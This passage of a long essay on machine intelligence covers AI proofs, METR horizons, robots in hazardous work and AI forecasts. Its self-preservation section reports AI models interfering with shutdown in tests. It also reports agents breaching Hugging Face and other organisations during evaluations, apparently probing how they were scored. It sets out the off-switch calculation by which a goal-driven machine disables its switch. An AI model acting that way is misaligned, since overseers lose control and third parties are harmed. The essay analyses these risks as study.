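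OpenAI's result on soficity, which concerns whether finite arrangements can approximate every infinite group of symmetries, also built on recent human work. Two earlier papers had brought the answer closer, though OpenAI's first announcement did not mention them. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote one of those papers, still called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary", according to Scientific American. An idea can be creative even if it draws on earlier work, as most human proofs do.

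The Riemann proof is the best candidate for creativity that combines existing ideas. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* maps the fields that five proofs draw on, two from work with AI and three from people, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 of 35 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest figures among the five. Mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in it.

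Zador, a neuroscientist, warns that he is not a mathematician and that a program sorted the steps automatically. The proof's length may also explain part of the result. Datta reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) that one team cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original. The map may count fields that only the discarded lines used.

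Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search at chess. The comparison is partly fair, because finding a proof means searching through possible arguments, but there are too many for a blind search ever to reach a proof of this length. Claude has to pick out the promising ones, much as people do when they have a good idea about where to look.

Nobody has yet identified a result in which a machine changed the rules of a field. This is weak evidence that machines can't do it, because mathematicians often recognise such a change only years later, and they do not yet understand the Riemann proof. Most human mathematicians never change the rules of their field, so a forecast of human-level creative thought does not require every machine to do so.

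In biology it is harder to say who had the idea. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude used those findings, it may have combined or extended what the group knew, but the group already knew about the system. No tool can settle who contributed what in the way that Lean can check a proof, so this case is poor evidence of creativity until both sides publish a full record of the work.

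Mathematics has a similar dispute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for nearly a year with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, and Buckmaster believes OpenAI was tipped off about their approach. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but according to The Pioneer, it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models. If their work did contribute, the proof would still be valid, but less of the idea would be the machine's own.

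### Solving a problem that someone else has set

An independent worker has to choose a problem, solve it and judge the result. Machines have come furthest at solving. METR's time horizon is the standard measure of how long a task they can complete. METR times skilled people on tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software, and then runs a model on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

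*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task in human hours. The model itself may finish in minutes.

In METR's figures for 2026, the horizon, meaning the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. It considers higher estimates unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. When a model passes almost every task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half, so the estimate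 depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling assumptions, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%.

A worker who fails half the time needs a supervisor. Under the formula, an 80% chance of success requires (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup> to equal 1/4. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so 16 hours becomes four. At 99% it becomes about ten minutes, although the curve isn't trustworthy that far out. In its original 2025 study, METR found an even wider gap, with 80% horizons about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Supervision takes less human effort where a computer can spot the failures, as in mathematics with Lean, than where a person has to find them.

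ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's newest test, measures a different part of independence. It consists of games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to discover the rules and even the goal. People can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5% or less. In September, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

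The scores differ because they came from different harnesses, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize got the lower score with its standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what information stays available to the model during a long game. Critics can fairly object that people built part of the solution, but the features did not explain the games' rules, so the result also suggests that much of the model's remaining weakness was in keeping track of what it had learned. The lower score is more useful for comparing models, as ARC Prize holds, but the higher one better indicates what a complete system can do.

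On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements.

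The October manuscripts may be better evidence of independent solving than the intern is, because one fixed procedure produced most of them and left little room for a person to steer. The more famous results involved more human guidance. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and pointed it towards a simpler version of the Riemann problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude suggested how long to make a crucial chain of mathematical transformations, and that Alpöge admitted he had not mastered some of the mathematics involved. He could not have ordered Claude to take steps he did not understand, so this is as direct a counterexample to Lovelace as anyone has produced.

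Outsiders often cannot tell how much help a machine had. A group of mathematicians tried to prevent this in early 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose rules barred any human mathematical input. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's team nevertheless used "expert feedback" from mathematicians. The company thought six of its ten answers were probably correct, and mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in at least one of them.

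### Choosing the problem

People chose every problem in the table. OpenAI turned to the Millennium problems after hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of them, and its researcher Noam Brown said the company did not expect to solve any. Even a rumour is a valuable hint that a solution is probably within reach of current methods. People also supplied the 4,000 problems behind the October manuscripts. But choosing well matters less to a company that can try thousands of problems for a modest sum each than to a mathematician with only one career.

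This works only when good problems are already available. Mathematicians have been collecting conjectures for centuries and have worked out which ones matter. In most other fields, a researcher has to notice something odd and turn it into a question that an experiment can answer. The Stanford studies come closest to testing whether AI can do this. The model had to propose projects within a topic, and its proposals lost their advantage when people carried them out. Newer models may do better, but nobody has repeated the full experiment with them. METR's finding that AI at Anthropic still works mainly as an assistant is consistent with the Stanford results.

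An agent that chooses small steps within a project exercises some independence. A person could hardly have directed each of the millions of messages that OpenAI's 10,000 agents exchanged. But choosing which lemma to attempt next takes far less independence than deciding that fluid flow is worth ninety years of effort.

### Judging the result

In a 1998 paper on creativity and AI, Boden wrote that the two main bottlenecks were expert knowledge of the subject and a program's ability to evaluate its own ideas. Lean has removed part of the second bottleneck in mathematics. A model can produce thousands of faulty arguments, discard those Lean rejects, and keep going without a person. This probably explains much of why models have done better in mathematics than elsewhere.

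Lean does not sort important ideas from routine ones. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI himself, complained that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not explain which parts mattered or how the ideas might be used elsewhere. Alpöge said his own code was "full of garbage". People have to do this sorting, and Tao has argued that mathematicians should now give more credit for it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Tao's view that a result needs "its right proof rather than its first proof".

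Not every mathematician sees this as a failure of the machine. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge's decision to publish a proof he did not fully understand, and wrote that work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin. People have also produced long, ugly proofs that were hard to follow until others tidied them up. Models could also learn to help people understand proofs. For now, though, anyone who wants to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true has to wait for people to work it out from the code.

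Outside mathematics, machines have more trouble telling whether a result is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the work and rejected both results. The team repeated one case with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got a similar outcome.

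There are only two cases, and authors may judge work that differs from their own too harshly. But the failure is consistent with the rest of the evidence. The agents could write the code and run the experiments, for which a computer gives quick feedback, but their answers fell short of what experts in the field would accept. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. To work without people, that system would have to recognise its own weak results in fields where no program can check the answer.

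## Whether machines without fear of death could be trusted with hazardous tasks

A mistake inside a damaged reactor or beside a bomb can kill someone, so it is more serious than a weak research result, which wastes time. Many people still think dangerous work suits machines especially well because machines don't fear death.

### Where the claim comes from

In 1900 the inventor Nikola Tesla predicted that radio-controlled machines would make war "a mere contest of machines without men and without loss of life", in a passage that Tesla Universe reproduces from the press of the time. He had built one such machine, a boat that he said had a "borrowed mind" because a person steered it from a distance. He also hoped to build a machine with its "own mind" that could tell what it ought to do from what it ought not to.

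Tesla's prediction was about saving lives. The claim about fear appears in Karel Capek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920 in Czech, 1923 in English), which introduced the word "robot". To convince a visitor that his typist, Sulla, is a machine, the manager of a robot factory offers to have her cut open. Sulla does not object and expects only that she would "cease to move". The manager then asks another robot, Marius, whether he is afraid of death, and Marius answers no.

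The first act contains three different grounds for thinking that a machine is suitable for dangerous work:

- **It has no fear.** Marius would walk into the stamping mill, where the factory destroys faulty robots, as calmly as into an office.
- **People can replace it.** The factory makes robots by the hundred thousand and sells them for $150 each.
- **It has no interest in surviving.** The manager explains that robots have no enjoyments and "no interest in life", so they lose nothing when they stop.

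A machine can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A Mars rover has no fear, but it costs billions of dollars and can't be replaced quickly. A program may be easy to copy and still act to keep itself running.

Later writers on military robots often combined the argument that robots are fearless with the argument that they are replaceable. *Do military robots have a future in land warfare?* (Geisenheyner, 1989) describes robots as the ideal soldiers partly because they are "absolutely fearless". A salesman demonstrating robots to American troops said that they "have no fear, and we'd rather lose one of them than a Soldier", according to the U.S. Army's *Robots can stand in for Soldiers during risky missions*. Colonel Bruce Jette, who helped introduce robots into the army, relied only on their being replaceable. According to Strange Horizons, he had no problem with writing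 to the manufacturer, "I'm sorry your robot died, can we get another?"

None of this shows that people could trust the machine. The full argument has two steps: a machine will go into danger because it does not fear death, and people can trust it with the task because it will go. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command argued both steps in a 2005 interview with the *New York Times*. A fan-site post, *Real Robots fighting our wars?* by Razorclaw0000 (2005), reproduces his remarks. He listed the advantages of robots, including "They're not afraid", then asked whether they would do a better job than humans and answered yes.

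Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave a reason for the second step. The blog Lemonodor (2008) quoted his argument in February 2008, and he repeated it in a collection by the United Nations' disarmament office, UNODA (2017). Suppose a soldier sees a figure in a doorway and cannot tell whether it is an enemy. If he waits to find out, he may die, so he has a strong reason to shoot. A robot can wait even if waiting gets it destroyed because, as Arkin put it, self-preservation need not be its "foremost drive, if at all".

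Arkin thought that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, for several reasons besides their lack of fear. They could have better sensors and combine information from more places, and they would not get angry. Engineers could also design them to avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information into what they already expect. According to research Arkin cited, this was partly why the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

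The argument about self-protection is sound, but it applies only to mistakes soldiers make because they fear for their own lives. A robot with no need to protect itself could still shoot a farmer without waiting if its vision system confidently classified his spade as a rifle.

### What machines have done in dangerous places

Robots have worked in lethal conditions for decades, and their lack of fear has rarely decided whether they succeeded.

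After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Soviet engineers tried machines ranging from converted Moon rovers to radio-controlled bulldozers. The Scientist's *Soviet Official Admits That Robots Couldn't Handle Chernobyl Cleanup* reports that many of them failed because of radiation and moisture, and that people had to finish the job. The Moon rovers did better than many others but cleared only about a tenth of the reactor's roof. ChernobylX (2021) quotes Valery Legasov, a chemist who helped lead the response, as saying that strong radiation disabled the robots' electronics. He considered bulldozers the most reliable machines in the early stages, whether radio-controlled or driven from lead-lined cabs.

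Soldiers and reservists, known as "biorobots", cleared the rest of the roof in homemade lead armour. According to History vs. Hollywood's *Footage of Chernobyl Biorobots Cleaning the Roof*, 3,828 men worked there for no more than two minutes each, or at most 128 hours in total. One machine working at the same speed could have replaced them all if it had survived for six days. The robots used on the roof had no fear of death, but they broke because they weren't durable enough to finish the job.

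The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011, still contains about 880 tons of radioactive debris. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had removed about 0.9 grams by October 2026, or roughly a billionth of the total, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). That month TEPCO put a new robotic arm into one reactor to take pictures and cut away rails and cables with water jets. The company expected this to take about half a year and hoped to collect several grams of debris afterwards.

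The robot arm for removing debris at Fukushima is 22 metres long and weighs about 4.6 tons, and people operate it remotely. The Japan News' *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (2026) reports that it can reach a much wider area than the simple device used before. Earlier robots had trouble reaching the debris, and in 2017 TEPCO abandoned a scorpion-shaped robot inside the same reactor after one of its tracks jammed. AFP's *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026) reports that full-scale removal will not start until at least 2037, although the target for finishing the whole clean-up is still 2051.

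More intelligent robots might help. *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Japanese government and TEPCO were planning a consortium to bring AI robots and drones to the plant. But some obstacles are mechanical. Ingenia's *The robots hard at work in the UK's most radioactive places* describes how contaminated dust and mud stick to a robot's tracks, so the robot can spread radioactive material into clean areas after its work. Much of the work is routine inspection, which requires good sensors and a way to get around.

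Robots have worked much better in bomb disposal. British engineers developed a tracked robot called Wheelbarrow in the early 1970s, and police and armies have used similar machines ever since. An operator watches through the robot's camera and controls its movements. In Iraq, one American team with such robots answered 500 calls between April and October 2005 and made 328 bombs safe. When a robot breaks down, somebody may have to take its place. The researcher Julie Carpenter interviewed bomb-disposal soldiers and found that this is usually the team leader, who puts on a protective suit and walks to the bomb. She explains in University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* that the operator can feel responsible, because he may see the robot as an extension of himself.

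In space, distance limits how much a person can steer. Soviet operators drove Lunokhod 1 about ten kilometres across the Moon by remote control in 1970 and 1971. But a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, too long to steer around a rock, so NASA's engineers send a plan and the rover works out parts of the route itself. This independence is limited, since people still choose where to go and what to study.

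Armies have controlled ground robots even more closely. In the Second World War, Germany built about 5,000 small tracked vehicles that operators guided by wire or radio, often to blow up fortifications. In the 1980s an American company developed an armed sentry called Prowler, and newer models could in principle have aimed and fired by themselves. Geisenheyner reported that they stayed under remote control because nobody in charge wanted to risk a machine "running wild". The later SWORDS robot fired only when an operator about 800 metres away pressed a button, according to Hayadan. In Ukraine, both armies now use ground robots to carry supplies, lay mines and collect the wounded. People steer most of these by radio, so an enemy can stop them by jamming the signal.

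Almost none of this work has required human-level thought from the machine, because a person has done the thinking from a safe distance. Machines can therefore take over many dangerous jobs even if the quarter-century forecast is wrong. The forecast matters most where remote control fails. Arkin expected armies to want robots that could carry on alone, as a soldier would, because contact might be lost. Nobody can correct such a robot's mistakes while it is out of contact, so it has to be trustworthy in a way that a remote-controlled bulldozer does not.

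### Reliability and caution

Small errors add up in bomb disposal, as in any long job. If any mistake ruins the work, a robot that gets each of twenty steps right 99% of the time succeeds only 82% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, or make one mistake in every 2,000 steps. Fearlessness does not change these numbers, so a robot that feared bombs but still did the work would be just as reliable if it had the same error rate.

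Being replaceable improves the odds in some cases. If the first robot fails harmlessly, its operators can send another, and two robots with an 82% chance of success each will both fail only about 3% of the time. But this works only if the first failure leaves the job as it was. Operators can't try again after a bomb has gone off, and a robot that gets stuck may block the only passage. The robots' errors also have to be independent. Two copies of the same program are likely to misread the same wire, and if they always make the same mistakes, the chance of success stays at 82%.

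Fear also makes people careful. A driver who is afraid of crashing slows down on ice, which makes his passengers safer. Slides from the defence contractor Robotic Technology Inc. listed "Fearless and aggressive" and "Riskier maneuvers and tactics" among the advantages of military robots. Arkin hoped that a robot with no need to protect itself would take fewer risks with other people's lives, whereas the contractor expected the same quality to make robots bolder. Both outcomes are possible, because a lack of fear does not determine how a machine will act.

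The usual reply is that engineers can make a machine cautious without making it afraid. Capek anticipated this too. In his play, the robots break their own fingers and smash their heads because nothing hurts, so the factory's chief physiologist is adding pain nerves as "automatic protection against damage". Real engineers have simpler methods. A spacecraft that detects a serious fault typically enters a "safe mode", in which it shuts down nonessential systems and waits for instructions from Earth.

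Arkin's own design is a program called an ethical governor, which sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. It checks the proposed attack in two ways:

1. It looks for prohibitions, which programmers derive from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break one of them, the governor blocks it.
2. It looks for an obligation, meaning that a human commander has ordered an attack of this kind. Without such an order, the robot may not fire even at a lawful target.

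These checks are stricter than fear, which can make a person shoot as easily as hold back. But the governor can apply a rule only to what the robot has recognised, so it will not protect a hospital that the robot has mistaken for a barracks. Arkin acknowledged that ethical rules are abstract, open to interpretation and often in conflict. In 2017 he thought such technology was probably a decade or two away from use in battle. John Arquilla of the US Naval Postgraduate School was more confident. The Deccan Herald quoted him as saying that his AI would "create fewer ethical lapses than a human force". He may be right, but people still decided whether the machines in service at the time would fire, so their use did not test his claim.

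### A reason to avoid being switched off

In his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro challenged the assumption made so far, that a machine without fear has no interest in surviving. In a passage quoted by Eshelman and Derrick (2015) in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, he predicted that a machine built to pursue goals "will resist being turned off" unless its designers take special precautions. It would also try to copy itself and acquire resources. These tendencies would follow from having a goal, without anyone programming them in.

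In 2012 Bostrom argued more generally that machines with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including staying in operation. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no feelings about death, but it has a reason to keep itself running because it cannot fetch the coffee otherwise.

A robot doesn't need to fear death to resist being switched off. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of fetching the coffee if nobody interferes, and a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If it can disable the switch without hindering its task, that chance rises to 90%, so a machine that always chooses the action most likely to achieve its goal will disable the switch.

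Whether a robot without fear of death would protect itself during hazardous work depends on its goal. If its only goal is to make one particular bomb safe, it will accept destruction when that is the surest way to succeed. If its goal is to clear as many mines as possible, it has a reason to avoid the most dangerous one so that it can survive to clear others. If a copy could take over its work, it would have less reason to protect its own body but more reason to make sure that copies existed. In all these cases, it may have a reason to ignore an order to stop, even when a supervisor has seen a child near the mine and needs it to obey at once.

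In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, Zador and LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to survive. Evolution gave animals both, but engineers can build intelligence without the drive. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to inherit animal instincts, but it does not answer Omohundro's argument that a machine would protect itself as a means to some other goal.

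LeCun addressed that point when he debated the coffee example with Russell online. He replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would be foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Limited goals do help, but clean-up at Fukushima may last for decades, so a machine told to finish the job could have a reason to stay on for that long. Safeguards also have to cover less obvious cases. For example, a penalty for disabling the off switch would not stop a machine from persuading the operator not to use it.

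Other critics doubt that real machines will resemble the one in the calculation, which compares every possible action and always picks the best. A machine can be useful by following learned habits instead, including the habit of stopping when told to. Omohundro and Bostrom identified a reason for a machine to resist being stopped, but whether it acts on that reason depends on how people train it.

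Russell himself thought that designers could remove the reason by making the machine uncertain about what people want. He and his colleagues analysed this idea in "The Off-Switch Game" (2016). In a simplified version, a robot believes that its plan has a 60% chance of doing good, worth 10 points, and a 40% chance of doing harm, worth −10. It has three options:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
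| Carry out the plan and ignore the person | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let a person who knows the truth stop it if the plan is harmful | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone if the person will use it only when the plan is bad. If the person sometimes judges wrongly, the robot, which is 60% confident in its plan, gains by leaving the switch alone only if the person is right more than 60% of the time. For a robot that is 99% confident, the person would have to be right more than 99% of the time. Russell's method therefore works best when the machine is uncertain about its own judgement, and it could fail when the machine is confident and wrong.

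In tests reported in 2025 and 2026, some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Specialists disagree about whether this was a sign of self-preservation or an effect of confusing instructions and artificial test conditions.

The evidence that agents can exceed their authority is stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR reported that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

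These agents caused harm while pursuing tasks people gave them, and METR explains the Hugging Face attack without assuming any wish to survive. The incidents happened on computer networks, so they are only indirect evidence about robots, but they count against the idea that a machine with no life to protect will stay within its orders.

These incidents also complicate an older objection to military robots. In *Who Decides* (2007), by Major Daniel David, an American officer objects that a machine cannot sense that something is wrong and act without orders. A machine working alone in a reactor would need some of that initiative. It would also have to leave decisions to people when it should, which the agents involved did not do reliably.

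### Whether a thinking machine is expendable

Dave Kowachek, an engineer at an American army research centre, said in the Army News Service's *War College Previews Future Robotics* (2008) that he was "almost glad" to see a robot with its arm blown off, because a $500 part is much easier to repair than a soldier's arm. Few people would disagree with him about the robots of 2008, which had nothing to lose. Some soldiers did become fond of their robots, and told a researcher quoted in Harper's that they had held a funeral for one, but their attachment gives no reason to think that the robot minded being blown up.

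The case is less clear for a machine that thinks independently, because destroying it could cut short plans it had pursued for months. If Kurzweil's forecast is right, the machine would also claim to have feelings. That claim would prove little if the machine had been trained on what people have written about their feelings, but nobody has a reliable test that could show it to be false. Someone who sends the machine to be destroyed in a reactor therefore couldn't find out whether it was only a tool or something that mattered for its own sake.

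Copying reduces the loss but may not eliminate it. If engineers restore a machine from a backup made that morning, it may have lost only an afternoon's memories. Philosophers disagree about whether the restored machine is the same individual. Most people would not agree to die just because a perfect copy of them was waiting in another room, though a machine might reasonably view copies differently.

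Designers could instead build a machine that wants to be sacrificed. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza consider a conscious probe designed to dive happily into the Sun for science. They think it would be wrong to create such a machine. If it deserves as much moral consideration as a person, it should be able to appreciate its own worth, and its designers have prevented that. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended designing machines that enjoy serving people. He argues that such a machine gets what it wants and would not be the same machine with different desires. The disagreement is partly about whether it is good for someone to satisfy a desire that another person installed for their own convenience.

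When a visitor asks Capek's factory manager whether he would really have Sulla killed, he replies, "You can't kill machines." This becomes harder to believe later in the play, when the physiologist secretly changes the formula and some of the robots become more like people. An engineer today can avoid most of the problem by sending the simplest machine that can do the job, and for most of the work at Fukushima or beside a bomb, that machine does not think. The problem returns when the radio link fails and the job needs a machine that can understand its situation and decide what to do, because the most useful machine to send would also be the hardest to treat as a $500 part.

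## Where forecasts become speculation

Researchers have been giving dates for thinking machines since 1950, and most of the early dates have passed.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | After five minutes of typed questions, an average judge picks out the machine no more than 70% of the time | About 2000 | Met about 25 years late |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
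| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not met |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Researchers have largely solved the problem of creating AI | Within a generation | Not met |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | People have the technology to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Not met |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | Machines reach human-level intelligence | 2029 | Open |

Others could test Turing's forecast because he specified a procedure and a pass mark. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges exchange typed messages with a person and a machine for five minutes and then say which was the person. When the machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to act like a particular kind of young person, the judges took it for the person 73% of the time. They were therefore right 27% of the time, well below Turing's pass mark of 70%.

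The pass mark is low: a machine needs to fool only 30% of judges. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, fooled 23% in the same experiment. In 2014 the organisers of a contest claimed success for a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 33% of its judges. Turing also underestimated the memory required. He expected about 10<sup>9</sup> bits to be enough, but Meta's Llama 3.1, which also met his condition in 2025, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times as much memory as he expected.

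Turing thought that a five-minute test left some questions open. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a contest with no questions barred, and Turing said it was at least 100 years away.

In 2002 Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, on whether a computer would pass a harder test by the end of 2029. Three judges each question the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer has to rank at least as high as two of the people.

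Minsky's and Vinge's forecasts are harder to score. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but he said the magazine had misquoted him. Muehlhauser, who tracked down many early predictions, found that people often exaggerate the hype of that period. Vinge's thirty-year deadline has passed, but he also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has not yet ended.

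### How Moravec's dates moved

In 2004 Moravec described how his own expectations had changed over thirty years.

| Time of forecast | Machine he had in mind | Operations per second | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A million linked chips, with spending on the scale of the Apollo programme | 10<sup>12</sup> | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | A supercomputer, with the effort that went into weapons laboratories | 10<sup>12</sup> | Late 1990s |
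| Mid-1980s | A $10,000 computer | 10<sup>13</sup> | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | A $1,000 personal computer | 10<sup>14</sup> | About 2030 |

He moved his forecast about 45 years later, although the price of computing kept falling much as he expected. He had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold. He had also stopped expecting anyone to spend billions of dollars on a computer for AI, so his new date depended on the same power costing only thousands. Companies did start spending billions in the 2020s, so his original assumption about spending now looks better than his later one.

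AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarises Moravec's record differently, as a 1988 forecast of 2010 and a 1999 forecast of 2040. The 2010 date was for supercomputers, and the 2040 date was for capable robots, not just their hardware. Anyone scoring his record therefore has to decide which kind of machine he was forecasting.

### Why forecasts cluster around twenty years

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that they most often put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. It also concluded that experts' predictions contradicted each other and looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. If so, predicting AI within about a quarter of a century would be a habit that experts and laypeople share.

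Part of this conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, where 62 entries carried the label "expert authority". That label could apply to an expert who gave no reasons or to a layperson who relied on experts, and an expert who used a model or an argument counted as a non-expert. Moravec, Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the mistake and pointed out that Grace could find it because he and Armstrong had published their data.

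Armstrong then divided the predictions by type of forecaster:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People who had chosen to work on general intelligence were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict that it was 10 to 25 years away. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but he thought every group except "others" favoured that range.

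The collection is also not a fair sample of expert opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. People who expect human-level machines soon are also more likely to publish a date. When Donald Michie surveyed British and American computer scientists in 1973, almost all of them correctly expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years, but their forecasts are less well remembered than Simon's.

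Muehlhauser suggested a milder explanation for the cluster. When people have no idea how long something will take, ten years feels like the soonest reasonable answer, and more than fifty feels overconfident. From a graph of forecasts, he judged that the median had been getting later by about one year per year. Such a forecast contains little information, because the predicted date never gets closer.

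AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers show a different pattern. Respondents estimate when machines will have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, so these researchers were not repeating a fixed interval. They changed their forecasts after seeing language models improve.

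Laypeople also used to expect faster progress than experts, but by 2026 they expected slower progress. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a 2017 survey in which the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked 849 people when computers would do human jobs as well as people. The median answer was 2039 among non-experts and 2061 among AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

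### Forecasts that were too slow

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers also estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel's figure for 2027 was 10%, and Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of that year.

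One event cannot prove a 10% forecast wrong, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. If the same people are surprised in the same direction again and again, that is better evidence of a mistake. Todd found such a pattern when he scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026:

- His own forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, was 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.
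- Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in July.
- Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He calculated that developments these leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

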